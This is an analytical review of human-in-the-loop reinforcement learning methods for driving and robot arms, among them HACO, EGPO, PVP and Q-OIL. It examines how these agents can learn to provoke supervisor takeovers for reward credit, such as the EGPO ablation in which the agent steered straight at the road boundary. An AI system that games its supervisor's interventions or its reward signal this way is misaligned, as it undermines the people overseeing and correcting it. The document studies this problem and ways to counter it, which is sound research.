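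But the theorem doesn't rule out the incentive in HACO, because it assumes that rewards are independent of the supervisor, and HACO's hidden reward results from a supervisor taking over. An agent can ignore every future takeover and still value the edge, since it gets credit in the table for steering left there. This would make the agent weave, as described above, even if it didn't expect to be rescued.

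The theorem about learning also requires training to execute every action in every state again and again for the virtual version of Sarsa to reach the correct values. Langlois and Everitt point out that the agent's random exploration cannot guarantee this when something replaces its actions. Supervised driving breaks this condition by design. A careful supervisor never lets the car continue over the edge, so training never produces the outcome that would correct the table's value for doing so.

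### Approximation errors and missing crashes

HACO stores its values in a neural network instead of a table. The network has to estimate Q for actions that are missing from its data in a given state, and it does so from similar examples. In the earlier example, an agent with a task reward proposes steering right when it is already beside the edge. No stored step records the result of that action. The nearest examples are the human steering left from the same spot and the agent steering right from halfway across, and both may belong to trips that ended in success. If the network generalises from them, it will overestimate the value of steering right at the edge.

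Bootstrapping then passes this error back to the approach. The virtual target is meant to use the value of the agent's own next action, but the network's estimate of that value reflects trips that a human saved. The learner can therefore overvalue the approach much as if it were evaluating the mixed policy. This is a plausible mechanism for Li and colleagues' explanation, although it depends on errors in the estimate and is not a property of their equation.

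Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, describe this kind of problem in robot arms. Their robots receive a reward for completing a task, and the value target uses the robot's own next action. They argue that when a human rescues a failing attempt, the final success still raises the values of the mistakes the robot made before the takeover. The policy then learns to make similar mistakes.

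Liu and colleagues' method lowers the value targets for those steps. Across five tasks, its average success rate was 82.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL, and the share of steps under human control was 32.3 per cent, down from 47.1 per cent. These results are consistent with their diagnosis, but the method also trains the policy directly to copy human corrections, so we can't tell from the improvement how much the inflated values mattered. Liu and colleagues describe poor actions and slow learning, but they don't report robots that sought takeovers.

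In some algorithms, rescues can distort value estimates more directly. Max-Q trains its value function on recorded returns, meaning the rewards that actually followed an action. If a human rescued the attempt, the return includes the human's success, which Luo and colleagues note can raise the estimated value of the robot's earlier errors. This can happen without any network error, because the return reflects what the human and the robot achieved together.

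In HACO, the takeover term partly protects against overestimating the action that triggered a takeover. It lowers the value of steering right when the car is beside the edge, even though nobody has seen the car leave the road. A network may also lower the value of steering right from halfway across, because the two states look similar. Approximation can therefore make approaching the edge more or less attractive, and the equations don't determine which effect is stronger.

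The agent loses this protection when the human stops taking over. If the supervisor always takes the wheel half a metre from the edge, the buffer has almost no examples of a car much closer than that, and none of what happens after it leaves the road. In an unsupervised test, an agent that recovers slightly too late enters states where it has little or no training data, so its value estimates and actions are unreliable. This could explain why Li and colleagues observed cars leaving the road when an exact table predicts only weaving, but they did not test this explanation.

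Recording a few crashes would help an ordinary reinforcement learner more than it would help HACO. When a learner has a task reward, a crash produces a low return or a penalty, and bootstrapping can pass that signal back to the actions that led to the crash. HACO would store the crash with no negative value to pass back to those actions.

Luo and colleagues deal with the missing information by asking people to mark states from which the robot cannot recover. They assign these states the value of failing until the end. If each step costs c, the value over the next h steps is

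−c · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γʰ⁻¹)

For example, with c = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and 100 steps left, the state is worth about −3.2. The algorithm passes this value back to the actions that led there. Luo and colleagues explain that correcting the relative values of actions cannot fix a state value that is too high overall. HACO's takeover term has the same limitation, because it doesn't change when the values of both actions rise by the same amount.

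Their experiments don't isolate the effect of marking these states. Removing their whole value-shaping method reduced success at routing two cables from 95.0 to 46.7 per cent, but that method also includes other corrections and guidance drawn from successful human examples. These states are also easier to mark with a robot arm than with a car, because a supervisor can often let the arm fail and then reset the task. This is possible with a car in a simulator, but usually not on a real road.

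Human rescues do not always inflate values. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, compared two value functions on an attempt to wipe handwriting off a board. The one trained without human examples overestimated states in which the robot had wiped away only part of the writing, while the one trained with them gave these states lower values and tracked the robot's progress more closely. *ROVE* attributes the improvement to human examples of recovering from incomplete and nearly failed attempts, which the robot rarely did on its own. The comparison covers a single attempt, and the method's data also include failed attempts, which a closely supervised car seldom provides.

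## What should a takeover cost the agent, and when should it be charged?

Driving toward the road edge can be worthwhile for the agent if takeovers carry no penalty, so an obvious remedy is to add one. A small penalty can leave provoking a takeover more attractive than driving well, while a large or badly timed one can teach the agent to do nothing. The driving methods that use a penalty differ in how they calculate it, which steps they apply it to and how they set its weight.

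### How HACO measures disagreement

HACO's takeover cost depends on the direction of the agent's proposed action compared with the human's. Picture each action as an arrow, with steering along one axis and throttle or braking along the other. The cost is

C(s, aₙ) = 1 − (aₙ · aₕ) / (‖aₙ‖ ‖aₕ‖)

The top of the fraction is the product of the two steering numbers plus the product of the two throttle numbers. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. The fraction equals the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so the cost is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

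In this example, each action is a pair of numbers. The first is steering, with positive values meaning right, and the second is throttle, with negative values meaning braking. Near the right-hand edge, the agent proposes (0.8, 0.5), a sharp right turn with some throttle, and the human takes over with (−0.6, 0.2). The numerator of the cosine is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.38, and the two action vectors have lengths of about 0.94 and 0.63. The cosine is therefore about −0.64, and the cost, which is one minus the cosine, is about 1.64. If the agent proposes (0.1, 0.5) and the human does (0, 0.4), the two nearly agree and the cost is about 0.02.

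Dividing by the lengths removes all information about how hard each driver steers or brakes. Some invented cases show the effect:

| Situation | Agent's proposal | Human's action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent brakes lightly, human brakes fully | (0, −0.2) | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Opposite steering, both at full throttle | (0.2, 1) | (−0.2, 1) | 0.08 |
| Opposite steering, both at light throttle | (0.2, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | 1.60 |
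| Opposite steering, human also brakes | (0.2, 1) | (−0.2, −0.5) | 1.98 |

An agent that brakes lightly when the human brakes hard incurs no cost, although the difference could decide whether the car stops in time. Strong throttle can also keep the cost close to zero when the two disagree about steering, even if the agent is accelerating toward the edge and the human is steering away from it.

This second weakness may have mattered little in practice. Human experts in the HACO experiments usually slowed the car when they took over, which brings the cost close to its maximum, as in the last case. HACO's proxy value also lowers Q for every proposed action the human overrides, whatever the takeover cost, so an agent that brakes too lightly still gets some correction.

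### One charge per takeover

HACO calculates the cost only at the first step of a takeover. Li and colleagues reason that the agent's action at that step made the person intervene. Later steps add no cost, even though the agent keeps proposing actions that may be just as wrong.

A charge at a single step wouldn't by itself discourage the actions that led up to it. HACO passes the charge back to them through Q_int, its separate value function for takeover costs:

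Q_int(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ · E[Q_int(s′, a′)]

This is ordinary bootstrapping with a cost in place of a reward, and the agent's own policy again chooses the next action a′. When HACO updates the policy, it subtracts Q_int, unweighted, from the sum of the proxy value and the entropy bonus.

Bootstrapping passes the takeover cost back to the actions that lead to the edge, just as it does the proxy value. In the earlier example of a car that drifts to the edge in two steps, suppose steering right beside the edge has an expected takeover cost of 1.64 and steering left has none. If the policy steers right there 90 per cent of the time, the average cost is 1.48, and bootstrapping gives the halfway action a cost of 0.99 × 1.48 ≈ 1.46. Once the policy steers left 90 per cent of the time, the halfway action's cost drops to 0.16.

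In the same example, the proxy value of the halfway action rose from −0.79 to +0.79 as the agent learned to steer left. Subtracting the takeover cost lowers these values to −2.25 and +0.63. The cost therefore discourages driving toward the boundary most strongly while the agent can't recover by itself, and shrinks once it can. This is reasonable for safety because an agent that reliably steers back doesn't need rescuing, but it gives the agent little reason to stay in the middle of the lane.

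### Why a flat charge left the car standing

A simpler design would assign a cost of 1 to every takeover, regardless of what the agent proposed. Li and colleagues report that the agent trained with this version of HACO never left its starting point in tests. Its success rate was 0.00, but its test return of 23.23 suggests that the car moved a little in at least some drives.

The same ablation in HAIM-DRL adds little independent evidence, because its results nearly duplicate HACO's.

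Li and colleagues attribute the problem with a flat charge to human reaction time. The person takes the wheel a moment after the mistake, by which time the agent may already be correcting it. Suppose the agent swerves right, then proposes (−0.5, 0.1) to steer back just as the human takes over with (−0.6, 0.2). A flat charge penalizes this correct action by 1, while HACO's cost is about 0.01. If such cases are common, the flat charge penalizes the recovery as well as the swerve, and the agent can't learn to drive.

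If the penalty for a takeover arrives late, bootstrapping can still pass most of it back to the original mistake. HACO's 30,000 training steps took about 50 minutes, or roughly ten steps per second, so a half-second delay is five steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, 0.99⁵, or 95 per cent, of the penalty can carry back over those five steps. The more serious problem with a late flat penalty is that it also falls on the action that was correcting the mistake.

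In HACO, if the agent already agrees with the human at the moment of takeover, the total cost of the takeover is only about 0.01, so there is almost nothing to pass back to the swerve that caused it. Under this formula, an agent could in principle swerve until the person reacts, agree with the correction, and get the benefit of a takeover with almost no penalty. Li and colleagues don't report that any agent did this.

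The two costs also differ when a car won't pull away. Suppose the agent proposes light braking at the start of a trip and the human takes over to press the throttle. HACO's cost is 2 for the agent's braking and would have been 0 for throttle, so it pushes the agent directly toward moving. The flat cost is 1 in both cases, which could help explain, along with reaction time, why the car stood still.

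The ablation changed the size of the charges as well as their form. The charge for a takeover in which the human and agent nearly agreed rose from 0.02 to 1. Li and colleagues ran this version once and did not report trying a smaller flat charge. Their result is good evidence against a flat charge of 1 in HACO, but only weakly supports rejecting flat charges in general.

ReF-HIL and Liu and colleagues' method for robot arms correct the steps before a takeover directly, so neither has to rely on a single penalty propagating back to them. However, a fixed window like ReF-HIL's one second can also include good actions. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time, and much of that driving may have been fine.

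### How large must the charge be?

In the first road-edge example, the agent earns +1 for each step the human drives and 0 for everything else. Suppose it also incurs a charge c at the first step of the takeover. If the takeover lasts n steps, the charge exactly cancels the benefit when

c = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, this break-even charge is about 4.9 for a five-step takeover and 18.2 for a twenty-step one. With a smaller charge, drifting to the edge still has a higher return than perfect driving, whose return is 0. Repeating the drift doesn't change the break-even charge, because every repeat has the same balance of benefit and charge.

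HACO has no explicit reward for human-driven steps, but with an exact table of values, its takeover term acts like a reward of ½ per step, which halves the break-even charge. The last column of the table below shows the weight HACO would need on a typical cost of 1.64 to reach that charge.

| Length of takeover | Time at ten steps per second | Break-even charge at +1 per step | Break-even charge at +½ per step | Weight needed on a cost of 1.64, at +½ per step |
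|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.5 seconds | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 steps | 2 seconds | 18.2 | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| 50 steps | 5 seconds | 39.5 | 19.8 | 12 |
| Human never hands back | no end | 100 | 50 | about 30 |

HACO's actual weight is 1, and its cost cannot exceed 2. By this calculation, even the highest charge would cancel the benefit only of takeovers that last four steps or fewer, less than half a second. With a charge of 1.64 for each five-step takeover, drifting forever would still be worth about 13.7, down from 41.5 without a charge. If HACO's "CQL loss temperature" of 10 multiplies the takeover term, the benefit is ten times as large and the charge offsets even less of it.

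Yet the full HACO agent learned to drive. The exact table may therefore overstate the benefit of takeovers. Or the cost may work mainly by showing the agent which of its actions were wrong, rather than by outweighing the benefit of a rescue. HACO's success with such a small cost slightly favours the second explanation. If that explanation is right, HACO's no-cost ablation is weaker evidence about exploitation than it seems. A neural network could behave quite differently from the table, so the calculation can't settle which explanation is correct.

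HACO penalizes the agent only at the start of a takeover, so a longer takeover is more valuable to the agent but adds no penalty. Li and colleagues compared frequent, short takeovers with rare, long ones. The rare, long takeovers made the penalties sparse, and the agent trained with them had a success rate of 0.397, less than half the full method's, and a test return of 220.03.

The break-even calculation predicts a result in this direction, but other causes are possible. A person who rarely intervenes also corrects fewer mistakes, and a long demonstration includes a lot of easy driving that the agent may already be able to do. Li and colleagues ran this version only once. They also don't say how many separate takeovers made up the 8,316 human-driven steps in the full method, so the typical length of a takeover is unknown for the successful agents too.

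Designers can compensate for long takeovers by giving the cost more weight. In HAIM-DRL, Huang and colleagues keep HACO's cosine cost and charge it at the same step, but they multiply Q_int by an adjustable number, β. They note that a higher β encourages policies that depend less on takeovers. The proxy value has its own multiplier, so the effect depends mainly on the ratio between the two. To calculate that ratio, a designer would need to know how long takeovers will last and how much credit the agent gets for them, and both can change during training.

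Charging the agent 1 for every step the human drives cancels a benefit of 1 per step, however long the takeover lasts. The drawback is that the total charge also depends on when the person decides to hand back control. A nervous supervisor who holds on for an extra ten seconds would add about a hundred charges for a single mistake.

### Adjusting the weight during training

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* introduces EGPO, a method that penalizes the agent for every overridden step and adjusts the weight of the penalty automatically. In most of the experiments, the supervisor was a pre-trained driving policy rather than a human, and it succeeded in 86 per cent of tests. At each step, the supervisor calculates how likely it would be to choose the agent's proposed action, and it takes over if that probability is below a threshold. It checks the action before the car carries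 it out, so it has no reaction delay.

EGPO also uses a task reward. The training problem is to maximise that reward while keeping the number of overridden steps per trip below a limit, which the group set at 20. A standard way to handle such a limit is to turn it into a penalty:

total = reward − λ · (overridden steps − 20)

The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays below it. A designer using EGPO therefore chooses how much help is acceptable, and the algorithm finds the penalty that keeps help to that level.

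Simple updates to λ tend to overshoot, so it swings between too high and too low. EGPO instead uses a PID controller, a common engineering device for holding a quantity near a target. It sets λ from how far the agent is over the limit now, how far over it has been in total, and how quickly the excess is changing. The first is multiplied by 5, so for an agent that needs 30 overridden steps per trip, ten above the limit, that term alone adds 50 to λ.

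The group ran each version five times in MetaDrive. The unsupervised tests used 50 scenes that were not part of training.

| Version of EGPO | Test return | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 388.37 | 0.85 ± 0.05 |
| No limit on takeovers | 38.31 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Limit kept, but without the PID controller | 338.80 | 0.67 ± 0.10 |
| Limit kept, but task reward always zero | 379.91 | 0.79 ± 0.06 |

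The version without a limit is better evidence of provoked takeovers than HACO's no-cost ablation. It failed in all five runs, and the group reports that takeovers became extremely frequent during training as the agent learned to drive straight at the road boundary. The agent still received a task reward for progress and arrival. In the same experiments, an agent trained with SAC on only rewards and collision penalties, without an expert, succeeded 68 per cent of the time. These results make it harder to argue that the agent failed only because it had lost a useful training signal.

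Some doubts remain because the paper gives no figure for how often the expert took over, and the experiment comes from the same group as HACO. The lack of crashes in the training data could also have distorted the agent's value estimates near the edge of the road, as it could with a human supervisor.

A flat penalty for takeovers failed in HACO, but an EGPO agent trained with one and no task reward succeeded 79 per cent of the time. Each overridden step counted as 1, however wrong the agent's action was, and takeovers were the only supervision. This fits Li and colleagues' view that reaction time caused the failure in HACO, since EGPO's programmed expert reacts without delay. But the EGPO agents also trained for about 200,000 steps, against 30,000 for full HACO, and the weight on their penalty could fall as they improved.

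In EGPO's small trial with a human supervisor, the agent received a fixed penalty each time the supervisor pressed the takeover paddle, and it succeeded in 90 per cent of tests. This suggests that a fixed penalty can work despite the supervisor's reaction time. But the agent also had a task reward, which it would have missed by staying still, so refusing to move was a poor strategy from the start.

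In EGPO's other experiments, training suffered when the agent couldn't avoid the takeover penalty. Raising the threshold makes the expert stricter, and results got worse above 0.05. At a threshold of 1, the expert drives all the time and λ grows very large, and the agent can't learn from a penalty that applies whatever it does. Weaker experts, with success rates of 60 and 30 per cent, also produced weaker agents. The researchers suggest that these experts took over erratically, which would make the penalties erratic too.

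### Subtracting the charge from the reward

When there is a task reward, the simplest option is to subtract the charge from it, without a second value function. Researchers did this before HACO. In one early example, people blocked catastrophic actions by agents learning Atari games, and the algorithm penalized the agent each time. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, applied the idea to cars. Their reward is

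shaped reward = task reward − 10, at the first step of a takeover

and the ordinary task reward at every other step. They leave the rest of the takeover free because the human is then driving, so those states are not the agent's fault.

The task reward includes +10 for completing the manoeuvre and −10 for a collision. A takeover carries the same penalty as a collision. Ignoring smaller terms for speed or steering, a trip with one takeover and a successful finish earns at most 0, while an unassisted success can earn up to 10. Bootstrapping carries the takeover penalty, like any other reward, back into the value estimates for the actions that led to it.

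Wu and colleagues offer a proof that their penalty doesn't change which policy is best. It relies on a known result about *potential-based* rewards. Each state s has a number, its potential Φ(s), and the reward for moving from s to s′ gets an extra term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole trip these terms cancel out, except for a part that depends only on where the trip began, so they can't change the ranking of policies. Wu and colleagues set Φ to −10/γ for states the human finds unacceptable and 0 for the rest, so moving from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one adds −10 to the reward.

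The proof leaves out the step back to an acceptable state. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the same formula adds 10/0.95, or about +10.5, when the car returns. Discounting over one step reduces this to exactly 10, which cancels the penalty. The paper's reward doesn't include this term, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

To prevent provoked takeovers, a penalty must change the best policy under supervision without changing the best policy for driving alone. If the best policy under supervision is to seek rescue, a penalty that left it unchanged would be useless. A takeover penalty can meet both requirements if good driving never triggers a takeover, because a good driver then never incurs the penalty.

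That condition depends on the supervisor. Wu and colleagues' proof assumes that a person always judges the same state in the same way, which they acknowledge is hard to maintain in practice. People get tired, differ from one another, and can't precisely identify the camera-like images the agent receives. A supervisor who intervenes during safe but unfamiliar manoeuvres would teach the agent to avoid them.

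Their experiments show that training with this penalty can work, but give little evidence about whether it prevents provoked takeovers. They used two tasks in CARLA. In an unprotected left turn, the agent controlled only the pedals, so it could not have steered toward the road edge. In a motorway traffic jam, it controlled only the steering. To make the comparison fair, a network trained to imitate a person supervised the agent and took over under the same conditions in every run.

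In the traffic jam, Wu and colleagues' agent travelled 80.15 metres on average before the test ended, close to the maximum of 80. Two competing methods averaged 79.26 and 76.27 metres, but they also penalized takeovers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Wu and colleagues also trained a version without the penalty and concluded that the penalty helps. They published learning curves for that version but no success rates, and they don't describe an agent that sought takeovers.

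The four designs compare as follows:

| Method | Steps that incur a charge | Size of one charge | Weight | Supervisor in the main experiments | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | First step of a takeover | 0 to 2, depending on the angle between actions | Fixed at 1 | Person | No |
| HAIM-DRL | First step of a takeover | 0 to 2, depending on the angle between actions | Chosen by the designer | Person | No |
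| EGPO | Every overridden step | 1 | Adjusted during training | Program | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues' method | First step of a takeover | 10 | Fixed | Network that imitates a person | Yes |

Later methods have not settled on one of these designs. PVP has no takeover cost, while PE-RLHF keeps a mechanism for minimising takeovers, which Huang and colleagues present as a way to reduce the supervisor's mental workload.

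### Does charging for takeovers make the agent too cautious?

Li and colleagues list over-cautious driving as a limitation of HACO. Their agent drove slowly compared with agents trained on rewards, and it often gave way at intersections. They say it learned this from the demonstrations, because the supervisors tended to slow the car during rescues.

The test results are consistent with slower driving. HACO and the SAC agent reached the destination about equally often, but SAC's return, which includes a reward for speed, was 386.77, while HACO's was 349.25. The human driver arrived more often than either but had a return of 358.19. HACO's agent may therefore have learned the person's normal pace as well as their emergency braking.

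The form of the takeover cost could add to this. If the agent proposes gentle throttle and the human brakes gently, with no steering, the cost is 2, the highest possible. If the agent proposes full braking in the same situation, the cost is 0. When most takeovers begin with the human slowing down, the agent therefore incurs no cost for braking too hard and a high cost for not braking at all. The proxy value does not offset this, because it is also higher for the human's braking than for the agent's throttle.

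EGPO shows that an agent can be charged for takeovers and still drive at a normal speed. Its agents averaged 27.52 km/h, similar to the expert, while agents that only imitated the expert's recorded driving averaged 15.05 km/h. Unlike HACO, EGPO has a reward for progress, a programmed expert and a cost that ignores the direction of the agent's action, and any of these could explain why its agents' speeds differ from HACO's. Researchers could measure how much HACO's cost affects speed by training agents with different weights on it while keeping the supervisor's braking habits the same.

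## Can the incentive be removed without charging for takeovers?

Penalizing takeovers counteracts the agent's incentive to provoke them, but the size, form and timing of the penalty are hard to get right. Other methods use no penalty and instead change what the agent learns from takeovers. Some limit the credit given to a takeover, some stop that credit from reaching earlier actions, and some use no value function.

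### Fixed labels in PVP

PVP's labels are +1 for the human's action aₕ and −1 for the overridden proposal aₙ. At each human-driven step, the algorithm fits Q to these labels by minimising

[Q(s, aₕ) − 1]² + [Q(s, aₙ) + 1]²

A second loss does the bootstrapping, without any reward. It covers every stored step, whoever was driving:

[Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′)]²

Here a is the action that moved the car, and the maximum is over all possible next actions. Multiplying out the labelling loss shows how PVP differs from HACO:

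Q(s, aₕ)² + Q(s, aₙ)² + 2[Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, aₕ)] + 2

The expression in square brackets is HACO's takeover term. The squared terms are new. They grow as the values move away from zero, which keeps the values from increasing without limit.

Peng and colleagues compared the two methods in MetaDrive with three kinds of controls. Each run lasted 40,000 steps.

| Controls | Method | Steps driven by the human | Crashes in training | Success rate when tested alone |
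|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | HACO | 21,200 (53%) | 42 | 0.36 |
| Steering wheel | PVP | 10,300 (26%) | 12 | 0.81 |
| Gamepad | HACO | 28,400 (71%) | 55 | 0.00 |
| Gamepad | PVP | 7,400 (19%) | 21 | 0.92 |
| Keyboard | HACO | 19,200 (48%) | 130 | 0.14 |
| Keyboard | PVP | 14,600 (37%) | 77 | 0.86 |

PVP needed less human driving than HACO in every case, although HACO penalizes the agent for takeovers and PVP doesn't. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, the researchers used PVP to train a driving agent in 16 minutes, with a human driving for 1,200 of the 20,000 steps.

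The size of PVP's advantage is uncertain. Only PVP's keyboard result includes a measure of spread, and each success rate comes from the best version of the agent saved during training. Peng and colleagues also set HACO's "CQL loss temperature" to 1, whereas Li and colleagues listed 10, so their HACO agents may have trained under worse settings than the originals.

People using a gamepad tend to push the thumbstick to its limits, which produces the extreme actions that Peng and colleagues blame for the failure of unbounded values. They also took HACO agents saved at different points in a CARLA training run and tested them on a straight road, where the steering should stay close to zero. Agents saved later in training steered less steadily, which forces a supervisor to take over often. An agent can therefore get worse at lane-keeping, and need more takeovers, for a reason that penalizing takeovers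 doesn't address.

### Does PVP still reward the approach?

PVP's labels make long takeovers much less valuable. At a human-driven step, the human's action appears in both losses. If both losses have equal weight, an exact table of values would settle at

Q(s, aₕ) = ½ · [1 + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

In HACO's corresponding equation, the value is ½ plus the full discounted value of the next step, so credit accumulates for as long as the human drives. At γ = 0.99, endless human driving is worth 50 in HACO's table but only 0.99 in PVP's, because PVP's equation halves the value of the next step each time. An agent trained with PVP therefore gains almost nothing from making a takeover last longer.

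Driving toward the edge can still gain value because bootstrapping passes back the highest action value available beside the edge. If the human's steering there has a value close to +1, the action that brought the car to the edge can get a value of up to 0.99, and the action before it up to 0.98.

This weakness is smaller early in training. For driving, PVP builds on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous controls such as steering. TD3 uses the action its own policy would choose because it can't check every steering angle to find the one with the highest value. As with HACO, approaching the boundary therefore becomes attractive only once the agent has learned to steer back.

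Whether the agent then prefers the edge to the lane depends on where the human has driven. In the earlier example, the car drifts to the edge in one step and the human then drives for five steps. In PVP's table, that drift is worth about 0.98. Holding the lane is worth more if the human was driving in at least 49 per cent of the lane-keeping steps in the training batches. In HACO's table, the threshold was 83 per cent.

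PVP draws half of every batch from human-driven steps. If lane-keeping is equally common in the human's and the agent's driving, the human therefore supplies 50 per cent of the lane-keeping steps in the batches, just above the threshold. The two choices then have almost equal values, so an error of 1 per cent in the learned values could make either one rank higher. PVP greatly reduces the incentive in this example, but its equations don't guarantee that the incentive is gone.

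No published ablation answers this question. Removing only the −1 labels, or comparing Q in the middle of the lane with Q near the edge, would be informative, but Peng and colleagues report neither, and they don't count provoked takeovers. The most relevant ablation removes bootstrapping, so no credit can reach the agent's approach to the road boundary. The human drove 34 per cent of the steps in that version and 37 per cent in the full method.

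If bootstrapping had been causing many provoked takeovers, switching it off should have reduced the human's share by more than that. But the agent without bootstrapping also drove much worse, with a success rate of 0.22. A worse driver needs more rescues, which could have offset a drop in provoked takeovers.

The version of PVP with unbounded values required 8,000 human-driven steps in CARLA, 1,400 more than the full method, and its agent was much less successful. This fits the idea that bounded labels help, but it doesn't show whether they help by weakening the incentive or by preventing extreme steering.

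### Adding imitation to PVP

PVP4Real is the version of PVP that Peng and colleagues used to train a four-legged robot and a delivery robot within 15 minutes. It leaves the value function as it was and adds a term to the policy's loss:

−I · log π(aₕ | s)

This term is small when the policy is likely to choose the human's action, so the agent now copies human driving directly as well as maximising Q. The term applies only at takeover steps, where I = 1.

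An action that steers toward the road boundary inherits the same value as in PVP. But if holding the lane and drifting have nearly equal values, imitating the human's driving could be enough to keep the car in its lane. This influence is weakest during the approach, where it would help most, because there is no human action to copy. The policy network has to generalise from similar places where the human did drive.

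Peng and colleagues report that PVP4Real needed fewer takeovers than PVP, but they show this only as a curve, without giving numbers. They compared the two in MetaDrive, with eight runs of up to 40,000 steps and a trained driving program in place of the human. The program succeeded in about 80 per cent of its own drives and used the same takeover rule as EGPO's supervisor, with a threshold of 0.05. It doesn't get tired or react late, so the size of the reduction could be different with people.

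On the real robots, the group compared PVP4Real only with an agent that copied about 2,000 steps of recorded human control. The delivery robot travelled the length of an empty corridor in all 20 trials with PVP4Real, and in a quarter of them with the copying agent. When a person unexpectedly stepped in front of the robot, PVP4Real stopped and then resumed correctly every time, while the copying agent did so 60 per cent of the time. These are good results for such short training, but they provide little evidence about takeovers because the comparison didn't include PVP.

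### Rewarding takeovers on purpose

*Q-OIL* goes further than leaving takeovers unpenalized and gives the robot a bonus for every step the human drives. The bonus is meant to make the robot explore the kinds of action people demonstrate, without forcing it to copy them exactly. In earlier PVP experiments, an agent given a reward of +1 for human-driven steps learned nothing. Robots trained with *Q-OIL* did learn, because the method keeps the bonus from being credited to earlier actions.

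The method has two value functions, which the paper calls critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward r, using the target

r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic adds the bonus b when the human is driving:

r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

In both targets, a′ comes from the robot's own policy, which chooses actions that the optimistic critic scores highly. But the optimistic critic's target takes the value of the next step from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. The bonus therefore counts only once, at the step where the human was driving, and doesn't raise the value of earlier steps.

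Suppose the road-edge example has a bonus of 1, a task reward of zero and a takeover that lasts one step. Suppose also that the agent has learned to choose the human's action beside the edge.

| Action | Gain with one critic | Gain with two critics |
|---|---|---|
| Human steers left beside the edge | 1 | 1 |
| Agent steers right one step earlier | 0.99 | 0 |
| Agent steers right two steps earlier | 0.98 | 0 |

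With one critic, the difference grows with the length of the takeover. A five-step takeover makes the approach action worth 4.85, as in the earlier example with a reward of +1 per step. With two critics, the approach still gains nothing, however long the human drives, although the agent has a reason to steer left when it is beside the edge.

The *Q-OIL* paper tested this in simulated robot-arm tasks, with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. The supervisor was a program that tended to take over when progress stalled, a rule based on the paper's own study of people. With two critics, the success rate was stable across the range of bonuses, but with one critic it fell as the bonus increased. This is better evidence about credit flowing back from takeovers than any of the driving ablations, because the two versions used the same bonuses and supervisor and differed only in how the credit flowed.

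The researchers also trained an agent to cross a 20-by-20 grid while a somewhat unreliable expert corrected it. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on its way to the goal. With two critics, the values rose steadily toward the goal and the agent reached it.

Both experiments confirm that passing the bonus back is harmful. But they measured success and the learned values, and a lower success rate doesn't prove that the agent was seeking takeovers. An agent could also fail because it overvalues every square it has visited and gets lost.

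The results on real robots are encouraging about takeovers themselves. On two tasks for a two-armed robot, the researchers compared *Q-OIL* with a similar method that had no bonus:

| Task | Method | Full task completed | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | *Q-OIL* | 50% of 30 trials | 18.1% |
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | No bonus | 0% of 30 trials | 25.2% |
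| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | *Q-OIL* | 70% of 10 trials | 10.7% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | No bonus | 30% of 10 trials | 23.8% |

In the backpack task, the supervisor took over 17 times when the robot received a bonus for every human-driven step and 36 times without the bonus. On three single-arm tasks, *Q-OIL* had success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the competing methods and needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. One person supervised the single-arm training, so differences in how that person reacted to each method could have affected the results.

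Using two critics doesn't remove every incentive. The paper acknowledges that a neural network spreads the bonus to steps that resemble the human's, and some of these could be approach actions. The task critic also learns from attempts that a human rescued. If it overestimates the robot's chance of recovering alone, as Liu and colleagues argue happens in other robot-arm methods, it still overvalues the mistakes before a takeover, even with the bonus separated.

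The paper also argues that the bonus fades by itself. As takeovers become rarer, a smaller share of the stored steps carries a bonus, so the optimistic critic approaches the task critic. This is true if the robot learns to work alone. A robot that kept provoking takeovers would keep adding steps with a bonus, so the fading can't protect against that behaviour.

HACO and PVP would need a task reward to adopt this solution. Without one, the task critic would have nothing to learn and could remain at zero everywhere. The optimistic critic would then score the human's actions and treat everything else alike. PVP without bootstrapping is close to this situation, and its agent rarely reached the destination. In a method without rewards, the credit that might make the road edge attractive reaches the agent through the same mechanism as nearly everything else it learns about the steps between takeovers.

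### Learning by imitation alone

HG-DAgger avoids the problem because it only imitates the human's driving and has no value function. Its training loss doesn't reward the agent for reaching a place where the human takes over. If the car drifts to the edge and the human steers it back, the agent learns to steer away from the edge but gets no credit for the drift.

HG-DAgger also doesn't correct the drift, because the human wasn't driving during those steps and there are no human actions to copy. Even with no incentive to drift, the agent may keep doing it because it hasn't learned otherwise, and need rescuing every time.

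Intervention-weighted regression (IWR) imitates both the agent's unassisted steps and the human-driven steps, giving the human-driven steps more weight. It has no value function either, so takeovers can't raise the estimated value of driving toward the boundary. But the unassisted steps can include this behavior, and imitating them could make an existing habit harder to remove.

Li and colleagues compared both methods with HACO. They ran each imitation method once and HACO three times:

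| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Test success rate | Collisions per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.04 | 2.38 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 0.64 | 3.39 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

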